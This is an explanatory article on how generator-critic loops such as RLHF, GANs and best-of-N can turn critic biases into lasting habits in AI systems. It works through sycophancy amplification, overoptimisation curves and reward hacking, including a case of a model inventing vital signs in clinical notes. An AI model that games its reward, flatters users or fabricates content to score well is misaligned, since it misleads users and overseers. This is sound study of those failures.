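# How generator-critic training loops shape lasting behaviour in AI systems

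## What generators, critics and dispositions are

In a generator-critic loop, one part of an AI system, the generator, produces outputs and another part, the critic, scores or criticises them. This feedback then changes what the generator produces next. Chatbots learn to answer helpfully in such loops, and some AI agents run one while they work, revising their drafts before the user sees anything. The critic can be a separate neural network, a group of people, or the generator itself working from a different prompt.

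A critic is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its designers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys reward hacking, in which a generator raises its score by exploiting the critic's errors. Its examples include sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of truth, and padding answers with extra words. Training changes the generator's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so a habit learned this way could remain after the critic that rewarded it is gone. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts. Whether these loops create lasting dispositions towards extreme, attention-seeking or persuasive output depends a good deal on the type of loop.

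### One turn of the loop

In one turn of the loop, a generator produces an output, a critic scores it, and then either the output is rewritten or the generator is updated. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. A user says they are interested in playing table tennis, and a language model replies that it must be a great way to socialise and stay active. The same model then receives this exchange with instructions to criticise the reply. Under the heading "Engaging", it notes that the reply gives no information about table tennis or how to play it, and under another heading, that the reply misses what the user needs. When prompted to rewrite the reply, the model calls table tennis a fun sport that takes quick reflexes and good hand-eye coordination, and asks whether the user has played before or wants to learn.

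Madaan and colleagues allow up to four such rounds, and they append each earlier draft and criticism to the prompt so that the model can use them in the next draft. Only the prompt changes, so the model is the same as before when a new conversation starts.

The same message could pass through a training loop instead. The generator would write several replies, the critic would score each one, and an optimisation algorithm would adjust the generator's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A single update does very little, but training repeats the step over thousands of batches of prompts. If the critic gives higher scores to replies that end with a question, the generator will gradually start ending more replies that way, including in conversations that no critic scores.

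### Sorting the loops

The main designs differ in three ways: whether the critic stays fixed or also learns; whether the critic is a separate model, a person, or the generator itself; and whether the loop changes the generator's weights or only the text in its context (the input it uses when it writes).

The generative adversarial network, or GAN, is the classic design with a learning critic. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator G that turns random noise z into images alongside a discriminator D that estimates the probability that an image x is real. They compare the two to counterfeiters and police. Both networks act on one quantity, which D tries to raise and G tries to lower:

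$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

For any given generator, the best possible discriminator gives an image the score p_data / (p_data + p_g), where p_data is how often such images occur in the real data and p_g is how often the generator makes them. Anything the generator overproduces therefore scores below one half. With unlimited capacity and ideal training, the generator and discriminator settle only when the generator reproduces the data exactly. An ideal GAN therefore doesn't push images towards extremes, because the discriminator would give a low score to images more lurid than the real ones. Actual GANs can fall well short of this, for instance through mode collapse, in which the generator's output loses variety.

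Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally keeps its critic fixed while the generator trains. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Forty contractors wrote example answers for the generator to imitate, then ranked several outputs for the same prompt. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings and served as the fixed critic while the generator trained to score well on its predictions. Developers can afterwards collect comparisons of the improved generator's outputs, train a new reward model and repeat the process, so the critic can learn between rounds. Some newer designs alternate much more often between updating the generator and updating the critic. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable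 Generation* (2026) describes one in which the critic earns reward only when it identifies a real weakness, the generator acts on the criticism, and the text improves on that point.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or pick the better of two, often without a reference answer. This type of critic can be used in quite different loops. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes judges that supply the reward during training, choose among finished candidates, or write feedback for a revision. Choosing among candidates is best-of-N sampling, in which the generator writes N outputs and the system keeps the one the critic scores highest.

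In self-refinement, the generator criticises its own work and its weights don't change. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes variants of this run-time loop in which a second model, or a tool such as a software test suite, does the criticising. A model can also judge itself during training. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, score its own answers and then trained it on the resulting preferences, for three rounds. The generator and judge shared one set of weights, so each update changed both.

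Self-play is a looser family of methods. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) defines it as improvement through interaction with copies of oneself or with counterparts that evolve at the same time, and traces its popularity to the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. The opponent is not always a critic. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), a single model both sets tasks and solves them, but the algorithm also takes a reward function as input. The SPIN method is closer to a generator-critic loop because, as *SPADE* (2026) summarises it, the model trains to tell its own outputs from human demonstrations. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reformulates self-play fine-tuning as a min–max game between a generator and a reward player, which makes it similar to a GAN.

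| Loop | Does the critic learn? | What is the critic? | What changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | Yes, alongside the generator | A separate network | Weights |
| RLHF | Between rounds, not within one | A separate model of people's choices | Weights |
| Training on an LLM judge's scores | Usually not | A separate language model | Weights |
| Best-of-N | No | Any scorer | Only which output survives |
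| Self-refinement | No | The generator itself | Text in the context |
| Self-rewarding training | Yes, through shared weights | The generator itself | Weights |
| Self-play | Often | A copy, an earlier version or an outside reward | Weights |

Actor-critic reinforcement learning uses "critic" in a different sense, for a component that estimates how much reward is still to come. *ACtuAL* (2017), a system for generating sequences, contains both kinds: a discriminator that supplies the reward and a critic that forecasts it.

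### How a reward model learns from comparisons

People find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and their choices are more consistent than scores out of ten. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example. When asked who the South African president is, one model replied only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The person comparing them preferred the longer answer.

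The reward model scores both answers in such a pair, and the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the gap between the scores into a predicted probability that people will prefer the first. A gap of zero means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 means a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to give high probability to the choices people actually made. Because the predictions depend only on gaps, adding ten points to every score would not change them, so a single score has no meaning by itself.

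The label on the South African pair records which answer won but not why. The winner named a different president, but it was also longer, more polite and more careful. A reward model trained on many such pairs can predict the winners quite well by favouring length or tone, and it will then reward the generator for length or tone even when the facts are wrong.

### Measuring how far a generator has moved

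Because reward models contain errors of this kind, most RLHF systems penalise the generator for changing too much from its starting version. The change is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, each reply that the trained generator writes is given a ratio, its probability under the trained generator divided by its probability under the starting one, and the natural logarithms of these ratios are averaged. Identical generators have a divergence of zero. At a divergence of 5, the trained generator typically gives its own replies about 150 times the probability that the starting one gave them. The divergence measures only the size of the change, so a generator that became curt could have the same divergence as one that became gushing.

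Liu and colleagues write the weight on this penalty as τ. Its inverse, β = 1/τ, measures optimisation pressure, or how strongly training pushes outputs towards high scores. Many other works, including Lambert's standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), use β for the penalty weight itself, so a large β in those works means little pressure.

Best-of-N also applies pressure, and a larger N applies more. The standard formula for its divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 0.6 for four candidates. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used up to 405 candidates to reach a divergence of 5. Researchers like the method because it shows what a critic favours without the complications of training. Lambert stresses that it leaves the underlying model unchanged, so it cannot create a disposition. If developers then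 train the generator on the winning outputs, a procedure called rejection sampling, the critic's preference enters the weights.

### More extreme, more attention-seeking, more persuasive

The claims that an output is more extreme, attention-seeking or persuasive need separate measurements, though people often conflate them. An output is more extreme if it lies further along some scale, such as length or warmth of praise, than the starting generator's outputs did. This can be measured without an audience. An output is attention-seeking if it tends to draw a click or another message, which can be confirmed only by observing how an audience behaves. An output is persuasive if it changes what people believe or do.

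The critic's instruction in the table-tennis example was to make the reply more engaging, and the new reply ends with a question that invites the user to write again. The new reply isn't extreme, doesn't persuade the user of anything, and is plainly more useful than the original, so engagement and quality rose together. A loop becomes worrying when engagement keeps rising but quality does not.

Persuasiveness has the same ambiguity. A generator will convince more people if it gets better at finding and explaining true answers, but also if it gets better at sounding sure. Lambert warns that preference data can give too much weight to being supportive or confident compared with being accurate. We can tell the two kinds of improvement apart by tracking belief in right and wrong answers separately. If people accept more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, accuracy and persuasion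 have risen together. A rise in the share of wrong answers they accept (the false-positive rate) means the generator has learned to persuade regardless of truth.

### When a disposition counts as durable

The most basic test of durability is whether the behaviour survives removal of the reward. Lambert notes that the model at the end of RLHF is often the one that users get, and it normally answers them with no reward model attached, so any habit seen in public use has already passed the weak form of this test. A stricter form is to train the model further towards some other goal and check whether the habit is still there. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which learned exploits survived later safety training.

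Another test is whether the behaviour appears on prompts that were never rewarded. Ouyang and colleagues found something close to this for a desirable behaviour, following instructions. InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code, and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. The evidence would be stronger if the data had contained no such prompts, and they describe the check as qualitative. Still, if following instructions can spread beyond the training prompts, there is no obvious reason why flattery could not.

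The last test is whether the behaviour passes to a later model. Developers routinely train new models on text that older ones wrote, and a new model could learn a habit from that text. The habit would then persist without the generator that first acquired it, in a model that the original critic never scored.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A mathematical proof can show where a generator must end up under certain assumptions, but not whether a real critic satisfies them. Experiments with a fixed critic come closest to showing cause, because the researcher can optimise the generator harder against the critic while keeping everything else the same. They need a second measure of quality to compare with the critic's score, and that measure is often just another model. When the critic is also learning, it is hard to tell which of the two models caused an improvement. *Learning the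 Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), a study of web page generation, addresses this by pairing generators and critics saved at different stages of training. Later generators did better with every fixed critic, so part of the gain came from the generator itself. When a model judges its own work, a rising score is weak evidence of improvement unless a separate judge also assesses the outputs.

Simulated audiences are cheap and can show which outputs win a simulated contest, but what the results imply about people depends on how closely the simulation resembles them. Testing the claim about persuasion requires human participants, though most studies can keep them for only a short time. Reports on deployed systems, such as OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025 for flattering users, can show that an effect reaches many real people, but they are poor evidence of its cause because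 companies tend to change several things at once. To show that a habit lasts, researchers have to measure it before training, after training and again after the reward is removed, preferably alongside a comparison model that had the same later training but never received the reward.

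## What the mathematics predicts when the critic is fixed

When the critic stays fixed, as it does within one round of RLHF, a short formula describes the generator that training approaches. The formula multiplies the starting generator's probability for each output by exp(β × reward), where β is the optimisation pressure, and then rescales the results to sum to one. We can use it to work out which behaviours become more common, by how much, and what kind of critic pushes outputs to extremes.

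### The optimal generator

Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the starting generator answers prompt x with output y, let π(y | x) be the same probability after training, and let r(x, y) be the reward. RLHF looks for the generator with the highest average reward after a penalty for its KL divergence from the starting one:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

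The solution is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is the average of exp(βr) over the starting generator's outputs.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a proof that takes only a few lines. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives r = (1/β)(log(π_β/π₀) + log Z). If this expression replaces r in the objective, the π₀ terms cancel and leave

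$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$$

The first term is the same for every π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_β, so π_β is the single best generator. Physicists have long known π_β as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived it in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it.

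The formula implies that, for any two outputs a and b, training multiplies the odds of a against b by exp(β(r(a) − r(b))). As in the Bradley–Terry model, only differences in reward matter. Doubling every difference has the same effect as doubling β, so a value such as β = 4 means little unless we know the scale of the rewards.

The optimal generator can produce only outputs that the starting generator could produce, and at any finite β it can still produce all of them. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this preservation of outputs as a guarantee against mode collapse, but the guarantee is weak because an output's probability can fall to one in a billion without reaching zero. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that when the penalty is weak, the optimum tends to concentrate its probability, so a generator can lose variety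 even if training works perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to maximising average reward. The KL penalty doesn't remove this cause, and it counteracts the effect only if developers tune it carefully.

### A rare style that scores one point more

Suppose 2% of a model's replies are in a striking style and the rest are plain, and the critic gives every striking reply one point more than every plain one. The odds of a striking reply start at 2 to 98, and training multiplies them by exp(β). The share of striking replies becomes about 13% at β = 2, 53% at β = 4 and 89% at β = 6.

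A one-point gap means winning 73% of comparisons, so a style that loses more than a quarter of them can still end up in nearly nine out of ten replies. If nothing but the style has changed, the KL divergence at β = 4 is only about 1.4, so a low divergence doesn't show that a generator still writes as it used to.

Best-of-N also raises the share of striking replies. The system returns a plain reply only if all N candidates are plain, which happens with probability 0.98^N. The striking share is therefore about 28% with 16 candidates and 73% with 64. The size of the score gap doesn't matter here, because the system only ranks the candidates. An advantage of a thousandth of a point would produce the same 73%, but would have almost no effect on the trained generator at β = 6.

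*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) applies the exponential formula to Qwen3.8-27B. The model answered trivia questions after a user had tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and it could choose only between the right answer and the user's. Because its instructions included a factual note supporting the right answer, it chose the wrong one 3.1% of the time. The critic was the same model, prompted to give a bonus for making the user feel validated. At the optimum for this critic, the share of wrong answers rises to 6.4% at β = 1, 12.6% at β = 2, 37.7% at β = 4 and 89.5% at β = 8.

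Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated these figures from the model's answer probabilities, without training any weights. They also designed the critic to reward agreement. The result is good evidence that a real model's probabilities allow a shift this large, but it can't show that training would produce it or that ordinary critics have the same bias.

### Which behaviours become more common

Let g(x, y) measure some behaviour, for example by taking the value 1 if a reply endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues show that the average of g changes by

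$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z(x)}$$

A covariance is positive when high values of one quantity tend to occur with high values of the other. Since Z is positive, a behaviour becomes more common on a prompt exactly when its covariance with exp(βr) is positive among the starting generator's outputs. The proof needs only the definition of covariance. The new average of g is the old average of g × exp(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g leaves the covariance divided by Z.

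For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the change can be written as

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

Here p is the behaviour's starting share, m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among replies that show it, and m₀ is the same average among replies that don't. In the striking style example at β = 4, p(1 − p) is 0.0196, m₁ − m₀ is 53.6 and Z is 2.07, so the share rises by 51 percentage points, from 2% to 53%.

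Under weak pressure, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the change is about β times the covariance between the behaviour and the reward itself. The direction of the change then depends only on whether replies with the behaviour have a higher average reward than replies without it. Anyone with the reward model and a sample of replies can check this before training starts.

The test can give the wrong answer under strong pressure. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreeing replies all score 1, while most corrections score 0 and a few score much higher. If one correction in a hundred scores 3, agreement has a far higher average reward, and it becomes more common at low pressure. But once β passes about 2.2, the rare high-scoring corrections dominate the exponential average, and agreement becomes less common than at the start. Similarly, a few very high-scoring flattering replies could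 make agreement more common even if its average reward is lower.

They also show that the rate of change at any level of pressure is the covariance between behaviour and reward under the generator at that level. In the one-point example, this equals the style's current share of replies times one minus that share. Growth is therefore slow at first (about 2 percentage points per unit of β), fastest when the style reaches half of all replies (25 points per unit), and slow again as it approaches all of them. Developers who stop at a low β and see little change could easily conclude that the critic is harmless.

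The factor p(1 − p) also explains why a model that almost never endorses the false belief to begin with should change less. Its p is close to zero, so there is little to amplify. Shapira and colleagues write that this effectively eliminates the effect, which seems too strong when pressure is high. With a starting share of one in 10,000 and a one-point gap, agreement reaches only 0.5% at β = 4 but 69% at β = 10. The trivia model was also given the facts, and its optimum was still wrong nine times out of ten at β = 8.

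For best-of-N, let U(y) be the fraction of the starting generator's outputs that score no higher than y. The probability that y beats N − 1 other candidates is U(y) to the power N − 1, and the change in a behaviour is

$$N \,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

As N grows, best-of-N selects almost only outputs near the top of the critic's ranking. This result is exact if no candidates tie for first place, because best-of-N involves no training that could fall short of an optimum.

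### How biased comparisons create the gap

Optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward but can't create one, which leaves the question of why agreement would earn more reward than correction. If human choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model with unlimited data and capacity learns a score gap between any two replies equal to the log-odds that people prefer the first. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can create a gap between the two groups. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement earns more reward on average exactly when the average log-odds in these mixed comparisons favour it.

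A small bias is enough to make a rare behaviour common. If people choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time, the gap is 0.2 points, and at β = 20 a behaviour that began at 2% of replies makes up 53% of them. This takes five times the pressure that the one-point gap takes to produce the same result.

Winning most comparisons doesn't guarantee a positive average gap, though. Suppose every correction has the same score, nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average reward is slightly lower than that of correction. The lower average makes agreement less common only under very weak pressure, with β below about 0.1. Above that, agreement becomes more common than at the start, because the exponential gives little weight to very low scores.

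Real preferences need not fit the Bradley–Terry formula, and when they don't, the reward model makes errors that no amount of data removes. Shapira and colleagues show that the conclusion still holds if the bias is large enough relative to those errors. For example, if all the preference probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's probabilities are wrong by 2 percentage points on average, an average log-odds of choosing agreement above 0.22 guarantees a positive gap. A log-odds of 0.22 corresponds to people choosing agreement about 56% of the time.

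Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder or more supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief, or because they hold the same misconception and choose the answer that looks right. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that shared misconceptions are the bigger problem when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. If so, using separate raters should make reward models less sycophantic. OpenAI partly blamed the flattering GPT-4o update on giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

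A dataset that covers both sides of a debate equally can still train the reward model to favour agreement with the user. Raters could reward agreement with a user who thinks a policy is a disaster and also with one who thinks it is a triumph.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests another possible source of bias. People who label text under stressful conditions may begin to reward different things, and if many raters share those conditions, their choices may shift in the same direction. Averaging over more raters would not remove such a shift. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. Most of the public evidence of annotator strain it cites comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from ranking chatbot replies.

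### A penalty that cancels the gap

If agreement earns too much reward, developers can subtract something from the reward of every reply that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that prevents the behaviour from becoming more common than it was at the start:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the one-point example, the penalty is one point. When rewards vary within each group, the penalty depends on β, because high-scoring replies get more weight as pressure rises. If correction already has the advantage, the penalty is zero.

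Among generators that don't increase agreement, the one trained with this penalty has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF optimum. The penalty leaves the odds between any two agreeing replies, or any two corrections, as RLHF would have set them. It should therefore preserve most of what the generator gains from the reward, such as clearer explanations.

Calculating a different penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This keeps agreement down on average, but agreement can still rise on some of those prompts. Both versions require a detector that recognises explicit or implied agreement, and a way to know during training that the user is wrong. Any such detector is another imperfect critic, and training may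 push the generator towards replies that flatter the user without triggering it. The penalty only holds sycophancy at its starting level, so any that was there before RLHF remains.

The paper cites earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. It doesn't test whether its own minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

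### The gap in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real critics favour agreement. They took questions from standard factual benchmarks and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and tentatively suggests that it can. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored them all using public reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

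The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The figure was similar across the reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested one. Truthful replies had the higher average reward on most prompts, so training should make the generator more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others.

Shapira and colleagues tested this by splitting the prompts according to the sign of the gap and applying best-of-N to replies from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the advantage and fell on the others. The theorem made this result expected, because the same reward model was used to measure the gap and to choose the winning replies. The new finding is that a gap measured on replies written to order also predicts how selection affects another model's ordinary replies.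 They also found more sycophancy in a model after RLHF than before it, but they compared only one pair of models.

The 30–40% figure is less certain. The two instructions could have changed the tone of the replies as well as their content, for instance by making the agreeing replies more encouraging or less hedged. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or strength of sentiment, so part of the measured gap may come from a preference for style.

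### When a critic produces extremes

In the examples so far, a behaviour was either present or absent. Modelling extremeness requires a trait that varies along a scale, such as how warm or dramatic a reply is. Let t be the amount of the trait, and suppose t follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) across the starting generator's outputs.

The first case is a one-sided critic, which gives a reward of c × t, so more is always better. The starting distribution is proportional to exp(−t²/2), and multiplying it by exp(βct) gives another normal distribution with the same spread and a mean of βc. The mean grows in proportion to the pressure, so it never levels off.

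Now take a critic whose reward peaks at some ideal amount t₀ and falls away on both sides, −c(t − t₀)²/2. Multiplying the starting distribution by the exponential of β times this reward again gives a normal distribution, but with mean

$$\frac{\beta c\, t_0}{1 + \beta c}$$

and variance 1/(1 + βc). The mean approaches t₀ and does not pass it. The table shows both cases for c = 1, with the peak two standard deviations above the starting mean.

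| Pressure β | Mean under the one-sided critic | Mean under the peaked critic | Standard deviation under the peaked critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 9 | 1.8 | 0.32 |

At β = 1 the two generators have the same average. At β = 4 the typical reply under the one-sided critic is more extreme than all but about one in 30,000 of the original replies, while the average under the peaked critic is still within the ordinary range. More optimisation pressure therefore does not necessarily lead to extremes, because the effect depends on the shape of the critic's preference. The drawback of a peaked critic is that replies become increasingly alike.

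Under enough pressure, a critic with its peak six standard deviations out would lead the generator to produce replies that it essentially never wrote at the start. A distant peak could also be hard to distinguish from no peak at all. If people's ideal is at t₀ = 3 and nearly all the replies they compare lie between −2 and 2, then almost every comparison favours the reply with more of the trait. The only sign that there can be too much of it is that the margins shrink at the upper end. A reward model that fits a straight line to such data would do quite well on similar comparisons, but it would keep rewarding the trait well past people's ideal.

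Best-of-N is gentler with a one-sided critic. The average of the highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.8, and for 1,000 draws it is still only about 3.2. The method can only choose among outputs that the starting generator actually wrote, and really extreme ones seldom turn up. (The unlimited growth under the exponential formula is an idealisation as well, because real replies have a maximum length and there is a limit to how much praise fits in one.)

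### Rare outputs with very high scores

A critic may also be right about nearly everything and badly wrong about a few unusual outputs. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible outputs. The first two are ordinary. Each has a starting probability of 49%, and their true chances of being acceptable are 0.9 and 0.6. The third is a "hack" that starts at 2% and has a 0.4 chance of being acceptable. The reward is 60% the true chance of being acceptable and 40% a spurious feature that the hack has in abundance, which gives the three outputs rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

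Among the starting generator's outputs this reward looks sound. It correlates positively with true value, because it ranks the two common outputs correctly and the hack is rare. Gans proves that as pressure increases without limit, all the probability moves to the hack and the average true value falls from 0.743 to 0.4. Applying the formula at intermediate pressures shows how this happens:

| Pressure β | Share of the hack | Average reward | Average true value |
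|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |

True value first rises, because moderate pressure mostly replaces the second output with the first. It peaks near β = 30 and drops below its starting level at about β = 120. The average reward keeps rising throughout, so someone who watched only the critic's scores would see steady improvement. This is a simple case of overoptimisation, and experiments with real reward models have produced curves of a similar shape. The β values are this large only because the hack scores just 0.02 points higher than the best output.

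Rarity offers less protection than one might expect. In a similar model by Dandapanthula and colleagues, bad outputs have a total starting probability ε and score γ points more than good ones. They make up half of all outputs when

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 2% and γ = 1, the required pressure is 3.9. If the bad outputs were a thousand times rarer, it would rise only to about 10.8, because it depends on the logarithm of their probability.

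The critic's error is hard to find when the starting generator rarely produces the outputs that trigger it, because a sample of that generator's outputs will mostly contain cases the critic scores correctly. In the trivia experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues drew 256 of the starting model's answers, labelled them correctly and used the labels to repair the critic, but the optimum at β = 4 was still wrong more than 33% of the time. When they drew the same number of answers from a distribution that favours those that optimisation might make common, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

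Training an actual model produced a similar failure. Qwen2.5-14B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical appointments, and a larger model scored the notes for completeness, giving credit for recorded vital signs. Training against those scores raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 0.8% to 22%. In a related experiment with newer models, the critic gave full marks to a note that listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other measurements, although the doctor had said only that the patient's vital signs looked normal.

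### How real training differs from the optimum

The results for trained generators all describe an optimum that nobody calculates for a large language model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that developers can't enumerate every possible reply, so they use algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the replies it samples. PPO will often sample a style that makes up 2% of replies, and training can then reinforce it. According to the formula, a reply with a probability of one in a billion would take over at β = 4 if it had a six-point advantage, but PPO may never sample it. Real training can therefore be safer than the optimum when the critic's worst errors are on rare enough replies.

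Researchers can study a critic without the uncertainties of training by applying the formula to a sample of replies. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does this by reweighting 8,192 replies per prompt from the starting model. This method misses any reply outside the sample, and it doesn't produce a trained model whose later behaviour could be tested.

The formula predicts whether a style will last through further training only if that training is ideal, and the prediction depends on which model the KL penalty is measured from. Suppose the striking style has reached 53% and developers then train the model with a new reward that doesn't depend on style. If they measure the penalty from the model as it was at the start of this new training, the optimum keeps the style at 53%. If they measure it from the original model, the optimum returns the style to 2%.

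The formula also treats every prompt separately. The best replies to a request for feedback on a poem depend on the starting generator and the rewards for that request, not on the rewards for a question about tax. A real network uses the same weights for both prompts, so training it to praise poems might also make it more flattering about tax returns. The theorems don't predict whether it would, because they don't model shared weights.

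## Experiments with a fixed reward model

Detecting overoptimisation requires a more trusted measure of quality than the critic's own score. People could supply one, but tracking quality through many training runs would take a huge number of human ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of people, and found that quality rose and then fell during training. Later experiments with other methods have mostly found the same pattern, though the appearance of the declining outputs varies much more from one critic to another.

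### The gold-model design

Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT. A GPT-3 generator wrote pairs of replies, and the researchers labelled the reply with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised the generator against each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score without optimising for it.

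The gold score counts as the truth in this setup, so any gap between it and the proxy score is the proxy's error. The proxy score kept rising as optimisation went on, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

The gold score, measured relative to its starting value, followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-N and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, and a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using up to 1,000 candidates per prompt, then tested it on up to 60,000. This advance prediction is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to old data. The second formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

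### Where the gold score peaks

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is a − 2bd for best-of-N and a − b·log d − b for reinforcement learning, which gives these results:

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
| Distance d where the whole gain is lost | a/b | exp(a/b) |

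Best-of-N loses its whole gain at twice the distance at which quality peaks, or four times the divergence. Reaching that point takes far more candidates, because divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. If quality peaks at about 150 candidates, the formula predicts a return to the starting quality at about 24 million.

Nothing similar slows the growth of divergence in reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, it grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows in proportion to the steps. By the formula, a run that peaks at step 1,000 would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700. Reinforcement learning also uses far more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so the same divergence can mean heavy pressure with best-of-N and light pressure with reinforcement learning.

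Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. In the reinforcement learning runs, a was nearly the same for every size of proxy, while b fell smoothly as size increased. Since the peak depends on the exponential of a/b, a small improvement in the proxy can raise the peak considerably. If a stays the same and a/b rises from 2 to 3, the peak distance grows by a factor of 2.7 and the peak score by a factor of 1.8.

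More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger generator started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller generator's.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data, such as answers much longer than any it contains. On such outputs, the proxy can keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Each point gained on the proxy then raises the gold score by half a point on average, however strong the optimisation, so the gold score never drops.

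### The same curve in newer methods

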